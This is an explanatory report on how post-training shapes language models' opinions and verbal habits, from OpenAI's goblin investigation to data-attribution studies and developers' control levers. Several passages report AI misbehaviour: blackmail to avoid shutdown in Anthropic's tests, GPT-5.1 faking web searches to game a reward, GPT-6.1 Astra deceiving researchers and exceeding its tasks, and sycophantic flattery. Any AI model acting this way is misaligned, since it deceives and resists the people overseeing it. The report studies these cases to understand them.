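### Opinions passed on through unrelated tasks

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues chose pairs of teachers with opposite preferences and had each answer 5,000 questions from one of three sources: puzzles about what a word refers to, general-knowledge tests, and school mathematics. None of the questions asked about these preferences. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small base models on the answers and gave the resulting students the survey questions.

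The preference gap is the agreement score of one teacher's student minus that of the opposite teacher's student. It was positive for every training path, question source, pair of groups and student model, including students from a different model family than the teacher. It was also positive on survey questions the teacher had not been trained on. The gap was largest for teachers trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and smallest for those trained with fine-tuning and then preference optimisation.

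The experiment doesn't show which feature of the answers transmits the preference. A shared habit of choosing certain option numbers can't fully explain the effect, which also appeared with lettered options and freely written solutions to mathematics problems. This seriously complicates tracing an opinion, because a search of the student's fine-tuning data would find thousands of mathematics problems and nothing about politics, while the explanation would lie in another model's training history.

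These experiments provide little evidence about the opinions models acquire in pretraining. Before post-training, the base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, regardless of its content. Liu and colleagues therefore did not treat those answers as preferences, and had no baseline for measuring the effect of the corpus. Bhatia and colleagues also left the contribution of pretraining to later work.

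### Losing the ability to take the other side

A model's default opinion matters less if users can ask for a different one. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can still do this after one-sided training. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six scales, and held out all questions about work and family for testing.

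With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every test question, including those about work and family, as intended. But they also became worse at answering from the opposite point of view when explicitly told to, which they had done well at the start. More training steps and a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model both made this problem worse. It also appeared with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

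To test whether the models were refusing the instruction or failing to understand what it required, Dierking and colleagues described a point of view and asked the models which of the two answers expressed it. The models failed this recognition test on most of the questions where they had ignored the instruction. Only a small share looked like refusals. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default opinion in place.

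This result is somewhat hard to explain with the persona selection model. A convinced individualist can usually tell which of two answers a collectivist would prefer, so a language model that adopts an individualist character should still be able to do so. The training seems to have impaired this skill as well as selecting a point of view. Some of the damage may be specific to multiple-choice questions, because some versions of the model that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words. With more training, that ability also declined.

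Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided. Commercial assistants learn from far more varied examples, so the size of the loss may be very different in them. Still, the loss differs from the problem with Japanese pumpkins. GPT-4o gave the local answer as soon as the question mentioned Japan, but a model that has lost the ability to recognise a perspective may not recover it when the user supplies more context.

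### Cultural norms against personal wishes

Post-training pushes different models in different cultural directions. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with what someone wants. For example, a guest at a dinner in India might want to start eating while the food is hot, when the custom is to wait for the host. The model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference, and neither choice is simply correct.

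After instruction training, Llama 3.1 allowed personal preferences much more often than its base model did, and Qwen3 did so slightly more often. DeepSeek and especially Mistral moved towards following the custom. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may make a model favour the user's wishes, while training for respectful behaviour may make it favour the custom. However, the models came from different companies, so differences in data, methods and base models could all have contributed.

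The country in the scenario affected the models' choices more than the people's age or gender. Their answers favored personal freedom more in Western and Latin American settings, and custom more in much of Asia and the Middle East. This could reflect real differences or stereotypes. In a five-country study, people agreed with one another least when they judged their own culture. The models reproduced this spread of opinion poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.24.

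Post-training can also change how much a model reacts to such details about a person. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, using 57 persona attributes and three tasks. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect of the persona in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but differences related to gender shrank in all three tasks. An average over all attributes would have shown an increase in sensitivity and hidden exceptions such as gender.

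## Tracing a habit to a developer's decision

A habit of wording should be easier to trace than an opinion, because a program can count the words. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs. Counting a tic doesn't show what caused it, though. Language models are known for overusing words like "delve", and Wu and colleagues review a 2024 study by Juzek and Ward that identified 21 overused words in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward suggested preference training as a plausible cause but could not establish the mechanism. OpenAI got much further in tracing the use of the word "goblin".

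### The goblin investigation

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI didn't publish the absolute rate, but a rare word can almost triple in frequency, as "goblin" did, without most users noticing.

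With GPT-5.4, a few months later, goblins became much more common, and a second investigation found where they clustered. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of the mentions by the matching share of responses gives the difference between a Nerdy response and any other:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

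On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. If the model had simply picked up an internet trend, OpenAI would have expected the mentions to be spread more evenly.

The system prompt for this personality described a "playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension with playful language. That could explain some of the goblins, although the published part of the prompt doesn't mention creatures. Because the word had become more common from one model to the next, OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, they checked how each reward signal had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers containing neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave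 the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by the creature words would have done so in about half.

Reinforcement learning can magnify a slight preference in much the same way as preference optimisation. Under the standard formula given by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the odds that an answer mentions a goblin change as follows:

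new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)

As before, β controls how far training may move the model. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, these answers score 0.1 higher than the rest, and β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of a goblin by e², or about 7.4, so goblins appear in 0.7% of answers. If the developer trains the next model on those answers and applies the same reward again, the share rises to about 5%. These figures are invented because OpenAI did not publish the size of the preference, and real training may stop earlier.

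### How the goblins spread

OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet the word "goblin" was also becoming more common in answers without it. The high concentration of mentions in Nerdy answers could occur whether the habit stays there or spreads. Suppose the word appears 78 times in 10,000 Nerdy answers and once in 10,000 others. If training triples both rates, to 234 and 3, Nerdy still accounts for 66.7% of the mentions, even though the word has become three times as common for all users.

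OpenAI therefore tracked both words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and the company concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training. This is the most natural explanation, but something else in the same training could have raised both rates. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

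The habit could also spread through fine-tuning data, because developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that the model mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

A small share of such examples can produce a strong habit. Bhalla and colleagues planted goblins in 5% of the fine-tuning and preference data for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The resulting model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to standard test questions.

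Another experiment suggests that the fine-tuning data may have been important for the spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under others. The habit spread much less when the training prompt described a "playful mentor", with a difference of about 62 percentage points between that prompt and others. But when a model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the average difference for three such prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

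If OpenAI's models behave the same way, the Nerdy reward alone might have produced mentions of goblins mostly in Nerdy answers, and these would have spread more easily once general fine-tuning data contained them. However, Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with example answers instead of rewards, and a much larger model may separate its personalities differently.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. For later training, it removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. This came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction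 to Codex's system prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the question.

OpenAI traced how the habit was amplified. It found the reward that made goblins more frequent and a likely route by which they spread to other answers, but it did not explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured creatures or how the reward assigned its scores. If another language model did the scoring, that model may have linked goblins with nerds because of its own training text, but this is a guess. It is also unclear how much ChatGPT's pretraining text contributed. Reinforcement learning can only reward a goblin that the model has already written, so some tendency to write about them must have existed, and OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have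 begun before GPT-5.1. The trace ends with OpenAI's decision to reward a Nerdy personality, though nobody there had decided to reward goblins.

### Habits that survived filtering

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to remove several habits from an OLMo 3 model by finding the training examples responsible and leaving them out. They had access to the full fine-tuning data and expected this to work.

To keep the cost down, the researchers used about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data Ai2 used to fine-tune OLMo 3. They started from the mid-trained version with 7 billion weights, trained only adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They then chose seven habits the model showed after this training. It put words in bold, presented both sides of an issue, referred to ethical theories, leaned towards liberal answers, gave answers in line with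 the Chinese Communist Party, told users that their feelings were valid, and refused potentially harmful requests.

The researchers ranked the examples for each habit with four kinds of method:

- A judge, which was another language model, read every example and scored it for possible influence on the habit.
- A probe, a simple classifier, looked for signs of the habit in the model's internal representations.
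- Activation methods compared how fine-tuning had shifted the representations of each example with the shift on questions that bring out the habit.
- EK-FAC, the influence-function method described earlier, estimated each example's influence.

They removed the top 10% of examples, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after removing a random 10%, then did the same with 25%. For most habits, the targeted removal was no better than the random one. Filtering with the probe appeared to succeed in one case, where a model stopped referring to ethical theories, but that model had also failed to learn to act as an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on every other habit.

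Removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples did not make the model use "your feelings are valid" any less. This is especially surprising because only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Part of the reason may be that the judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, so it may not have ranked examples containing the phrase highest.

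Rosser and Lee deleted all the markers for bold from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. Poor ranking can't explain this result, because the deletion didn't depend on ranking.

They also trained the model on coding problems alone. Nearly all the habits still appeared, including the liberal lean and the tendency to present both sides, but the model used bold text and validated feelings less often.

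Refusal was the exception. Filtering out its suspected source reduced it, and training on code alone did not produce it. When the researchers added the quarter of examples ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, the model began to refuse harmful requests. Together, these results are much better evidence of where refusal came from than a ranking.

### A test with known culprits

The methods might have failed because they can't find harmful or influential examples at all. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the whole mixture produced the broader misbehaviour known as emergent misalignment in 18.7% of answers to test questions. Rosser and Lee then used each method to choose half of the mixture to remove, and retrained on the rest.

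| What decided the removal | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Bad answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Chance | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| The known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge found almost all the risky financial examples, so it can identify a source that is easy to recognise. This makes the failure on ordinary habits more informative, but the judge might still miss a subtle source. Anyone could see what was wrong with the financial examples, whereas a coding problem doesn't look like a cause of political opinions.

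EK-FAC did little better than chance, even though it removed more risky examples than the activation method. The result therefore seems to have depended on which risky examples remained as well as how many, although random differences between training runs may also have contributed.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, had better results with influence functions. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were harmful. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed that rate, but removing the 20% with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each test 12 times with different initial weights and data orders, so a single lucky run can't explain the difference.

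A classifier that rated each example's harmfulness was much less useful here because all the advice was bad. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree, since the judge had to separate bad advice from harmless conversation, while the influence function had to identify which bad advice mattered most.

Even this success was a reduction of only 5 points. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it, and removing 20% still leaves enough for sixteen sets of that size. This is the same difficulty as with ten copies of one page, except that the examples here contain different advice.

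### Taught or brought out

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why most of the habits survived. Fine-tuning may teach the habits, but each example may contribute so little that no group of documents is responsible. Or the model may already have learned them as part of one or more assistant characters, which almost any question-and-answer fine-tuning brings out. Under the persona selection model, we would expect the second explanation to be right.

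Some evidence suggests that the model had these habits before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's mid-training covered 100 billion tokens, including instructions and written-out reasoning. It also included the Tülu 3 dataset, from which Ai2 adapted some of the later fine-tuning data, so the model may have seen something similar to an example that was deleted from fine-tuning. When the researchers started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in such text, its behaviour became more like the fine-tuned model's. Some habits became as common as in the fine-tuned model, but bold text, refusal and the validation of feelings remained less common.

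Rosser and Lee also repeated parts of the experiment with a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training, which they had to fine-tune for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better on this version, especially for the validation of feelings, and training on code alone brought out less of the assistant's usual behaviour. Both results suggest that part of the assistant's character came from mid-training. But after full fine-tuning, this version still had mostly the same habits, so mid-training can't be their only source.

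Neither explanation covers every case. The mid-trained model rarely validated feelings, even when the researchers gave it the beginning of an answer that went on to validate them. They concluded that fine-tuning had taught the habit of validating feelings, but they couldn't remove it from the mid-trained model by filtering.

The experiment was also small. A habit that survives the removal of 2,500 examples might depend more clearly on particular documents in the full dataset, and a model trained with adapters may learn differently from one whose weights can all change. Only 49% of the small version's answers passed a usability test, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 and 14.5% for the mid-trained model. Part of any change in a habit could therefore come from how often the model gave a usable answer.

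### What makes a habit traceable

A habit is easier to trace when its source is concentrated, meaning that nothing else in training would produce the same behaviour. A concentrated source helps much more than rarity or distinctive wording. For example, *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when someone asks Tülu 3 when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he did not. The paper traces this to about 250 examples that correct false premises, such as the premise that James Watt invented the airplane. These made up 0.03% of the roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples, a much smaller share than the 0.2% containing the phrase about valid feelings.

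Murray and colleagues looked for such sources by having a language model describe the questions and answers in the training data. Their program then searched for answers with the same fault and counted the features shared by the questions that prompted them. The results suggested that Tülu 3 may write unnecessary code in response to formal language because formal words were concentrated in coding examples. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses came from one coding dataset.

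For the invention questions, they also retrained the model with different numbers of examples. When they removed the false-premise questions or added questions with true premises, the model denied fewer true inventions and still rejected over 90% of the false ones. Removing the larger dataset of some 11,000 examples that included these questions also made the model less inclined to contradict users in general. The 250 examples were therefore the main source of the error, but other data made it worse.

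A habit can also come from a single bug in training. A forum comment by Jayjader quotes OpenAI on a habit of GPT-5.1 that the company internally called "Calculator Hacking". The bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This made up most of the deceptive behaviour that OpenAI found in the model after release.

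Investigators also need records from before anyone noticed the problem. OpenAI could compare goblin answers with others because it had the training answers and their scores, and it knew which personality had produced each response in ChatGPT. Outsiders may not know which model they are testing. Wu and colleagues report that in September 2026 Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version that repeated itself less, but kept the same name for the service.

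Developers of open models publish such records. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, used OLMo's training records to investigate why preference training had made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers traced part of the change to pairs of answers in which the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request presented as fiction and the rejected answer refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training on corrected data restored the refusals and kept the general improvement.

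An earlier study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describes a similar success with OLMo 2. Refusal was also the behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter, so it seems to depend on recognisable examples more than most habits do.

But finding the examples behind a habit doesn't guarantee that removing them will end the habit. In the same preference data, Goodfire found clusters of examples that taught models to add invented web links to answers on sensitive subjects and to praise nonsensical ideas about physics. Its corrections reduced both habits only partly.

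Records are hard to interpret without a comparison that changes one thing at a time. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, encourage their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse.

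OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after completing the release. This removed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which of them was responsible for the flattery. Separating the effects of even three changes would take eight models, one for each combination. The company also had no test for flattery before the launch. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the other test results looked good and the users in a small trial liked it.

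Retraining is least practical when the suspected cause lies in pretraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, training for other abilities had caused it, or safety training had left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They decided that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all the relevant safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the blackmail tests had the model acting independently with software tools.

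Several experiments support this conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related test when the AI in the scenario had another name, which suggests the model was partly following a general idea of how AIs behave. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set that included documents about Claude's principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Reinforcement learning did not undo such improvements, which counts against the idea that later training was the source of the misbehaviour.

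Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly. Their experiments don't establish this, because stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail even if stories about bad ones had never caused it. A direct test would be to pretrain a second model without the science fiction and give it the same safety training, which would cost far more than their fine-tuning experiments.

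## What control developers have over a learned behaviour

Anthropic made blackmail rarer in its tests without establishing where the behaviour had come from. But making a behaviour more or less common is only part of control. Suppose a developer wants its assistant to name the type of kimono and the occasion for it instead of calling every kimono a robe. Full control would require five abilities:

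1. To cause the behaviour, so that the assistant gives these details when it previously did not.
2. To predict side effects, such as lectures on Japanese dress for users who only asked how to wash silk.
3. To confine the behaviour to the chosen situations.
4. To verify it, including in conversations that nobody has tested.
5. To reverse it without disturbing anything else.

Developers have several methods for influencing a learned behaviour, but none provides all five abilities. The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on the evidence in this section.

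| Lever | Cause | Predict side effects | Confine | Verify | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules used in training | Often | Poorly | Partly | By sampling answers | By more training or restoring an earlier copy |
| System prompt | If the model has learned what it needs | Partly | To a product, less reliably to a topic | By sampling answers | At once |
| Steering vector | Partly | Poorly | To answers where it is switched on | By sampling answers | At once |
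| Edited fact | For single facts | Poorly | Poorly | By sampling answers | If the old weights survive |
| Output filter | No, it blocks or reroutes | Fairly well | To flagged requests | By counting its errors | At once |
| Withholding the model | No, it limits who is exposed | Fairly well | To staff and testers | Easily | By releasing the model |

### Written rules and how closely models follow them

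Several developers write a document describing how their models should behave and use it in training. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating good judgement. Clear rules are easier to verify. Anyone can check whether a refusal is one sentence long, as the Model Spec generally recommends, but careful readers may disagree about whether it showed good judgement.

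Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, proposed a minimum standard that a model should follow its developer's published rules, as judged by another copy of the developer's own model. They turned 118 rules from three companies into 2,360 test prompts. Anthropic's models met this standard 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so these figures don't measure compliance in ordinary use. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Google's later models may not have been trained to follow them.

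OpenAI's own test of compliance with its Model Spec uses 596 prompts about everyday situations. In one, a company has told the assistant to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, reported that GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some improvement was to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the rules since it trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and gave its own the highest score. Guo and Wolfe had people check the grading criteria against sample answers, but the grader may still have favoured its own style.

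*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a tougher audit that found fewer failures than OpenAI's test. An automated tester held long conversations with models to try to make them break their developers' rules. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The results of both tests are hard to interpret without their definitions of failure. OpenAI counted an answer as compliant only if it scored 6 or 7 out of 7, so a mediocre answer failed, whereas the audit counted only violations that a second check confirmed.

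The language models used as judges also disagree about what the rules require. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 answers against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that 48% of them broke the rules, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each put the figure at about 36%. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some disagreements come from the wording of the rules. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because the Model Spec limited assistants to generic advice in emergencies. The explanations broke the rule as written but arguably served its purpose.

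A high score also doesn't prove that the rules produced the behaviour. The gains in the constitution audit could come from training on the documents, from better post-training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested, and outsiders can't tell these causes apart. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) notes that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used for a given model. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to its constitution, but that score doesn't prove that the constitution produced the behaviour either. Kutasov and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that written principles can change behaviour, because it compared models trained with and without the additional documents.

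### Why a clean test result isn't enough

Even a perfect score would leave room for failures. Suppose a model passes all n tests, and its true failure rate on such requests is p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result is reasonably compatible with:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 596 tests, that is about 0.5%. A service with a perfect test score could still fail 50,000 times a day if it answered ten million similar requests daily. The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use. Tests that never mention clothing provide no direct evidence about kimonos, however many are run.

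OpenAI encountered the second problem in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited use inside the company, a model trained to work on long tasks failed in new ways that tests before the internal release had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. In a later update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it acknowledged that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

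### Changing the instructions

Developers can change a system prompt much faster than a model's weights, and a few lines can alter the model's behaviour substantially, as an incident with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, including some about baseball. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The change easily produced the behaviour but did not confine it to conversations about South Africa. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review before employees could change them and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

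In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to the instructions and other software around the model, not the model itself, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. The company ran experiments in which it removed lines from the instructions to see which ones mattered. It identified a line that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It also identified instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led Grok to repeat extremist views from other users.

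This was a counterfactual test, like retraining without certain documents, but each test required only a new set of answers. It identified which lines were necessary for the behaviour with that model. Those lines might have produced only rude jokes with another model, so Grok's training may also have contributed.

Prompts can also have milder side effects. Naming the user's country made stories more alike in all five models that Veselovsky and colleagues compared across languages. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, which could be chance. A company that adds "The user lives in Turkey" to its prompt may therefore get answers that are more local but less varied, and how much variety it loses depends on the model.

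Methods of controlling a model's behaviour can also conflict. In the constitution audit, many of the remaining failures occurred when a deployer's prompt had given the model a persona and the user asked whether it was an AI. A developer's rule against deceiving users about this works only to the extent that the model follows it over the deployer's instructions.

### Changing representations and stored facts

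Steering adds a direction to a model's representations rather than text to its prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a vector calculated from one kind of question, such as common names, could also improve answers to another, such as which city someone comes from. This helps a developer who wants more localised answers in general, but it is a side effect for one who wants to change only what the model says about clothing.

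Steering can also reduce a model's general ability, and such side effects are hard to predict. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions fine-tuned models on data that made them more malicious, flattering or inclined to invent facts, then used steering vectors to suppress these traits. This worked, but strong steering lowered the models' scores on a general-knowledge test. Adding the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning lowered scores less. Because the vector already supplied the trait, fine-tuning changed the weights less to produce it.

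Editing aims at something narrower, a single stored fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method called ROME, which treats part of one layer as a table W that turns a key, k, representing a subject such as "kimono", into a value, v, containing information about it. To replace the old value with a new one, the method changes W just enough for the chosen key to give the new result. In a simplified version, this also changes the value for every other key:

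change for another subject = intended change × (k · k*) ÷ (k* · k*)

Here k* is the key being edited, k is the other subject's key, and the dot means multiplying the two keys' matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the key for "kimono" is (1, 0), the key for "hanbok", a Korean garment, is (0.6, 0.8), and the key for "laptop" is (0, 1). An edit to "kimono" also applies to "hanbok" at 60% strength, but not to "laptop". The full method reduces the effect on directions that many subjects use, but related subjects can still overlap.

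Some edits should spread, however. If a developer corrects a model's belief about who someone's father is, the model should also change its answers about that person's siblings. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits for such consequences and found that existing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An edit can therefore change answers about subjects it shouldn't affect and still fail to update the facts that depend on it. These tests used older and smaller models than current assistants, but the difficulty doesn't depend on size alone. A concept such as the kimono consists of many associations, and changing one doesn't determine what should happen to the rest.

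### Filtering answers and withholding models

Filters restrict what reaches the user without changing the model. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card, the two products are the same model, but Fable has additional classifiers that screen for risky requests. A developer can change or remove such a filter without retraining, and can measure how often it flags harmless requests or misses dangerous ones.

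A filter can make it harder to know which model produced an answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers ran into the filters on an earlier version, Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers who used Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal. Anyone trying to trace an unexpected answer to Fable 5's training would first have to check that Fable 5 had written it.

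The bluntest control a developer has is to withhold a model from the public. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

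In this case OpenAI could detect the behaviour well enough to decide to withhold the model, but had not prevented the behaviour during training. Withholding the model did not correct the behaviour. It also protects only people outside the company. The long-task model, for example, failed during internal use.

A release is hard to undo if the public can download the weights. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that has published weights can issue a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone running those copies can also remove the system prompt and filters.

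### Comparing models by maker

Models trained on similar web text should express similar views if their developers' choices matter little. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, using 19 models and 3,991 political figures. They asked each model to describe a person, using prompts that didn't mention opinions, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they gave the description back to the same model and asked what its writer probably thought of that person, from very negative to very positive. They tested each model in up to six languages.

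American models answering in English were more favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The two groups differed in both developer and language, but the study also compared these factors separately and found that both mattered. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which covers 11 models, also found that political neutrality varies with the language of the prompt.

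Differences between companies in one country are more informative about developers. When prompted in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable towards figures associated with equality and environmentalism, and xAI's Grok towards those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The prompt language can't explain this difference, but the training text can, since each company chooses its own. Part of the difference may also come from the rating step, because each model judged its own descriptions. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, and noted that developers disclose too little about their models to make this possible.

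Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, came closer to separating the stages of training by comparing base models with the chat versions made from them. They gave the models short scenarios of conflict between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which side had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the model favours China over the other country, averaged over many countries. A score of 0 is neutral, and +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

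| Model and maker | Base model | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu AI) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.37 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China during post-training, while all three Western ones (Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral) moved away from it. Six of the seven therefore moved in the direction their origin would suggest, but a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time if each direction were equally likely. A test that also accounted for the size of the changes gave stronger evidence of a pattern. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM's base model behaved so differently from the others that it may already have been trained on some instruction data.

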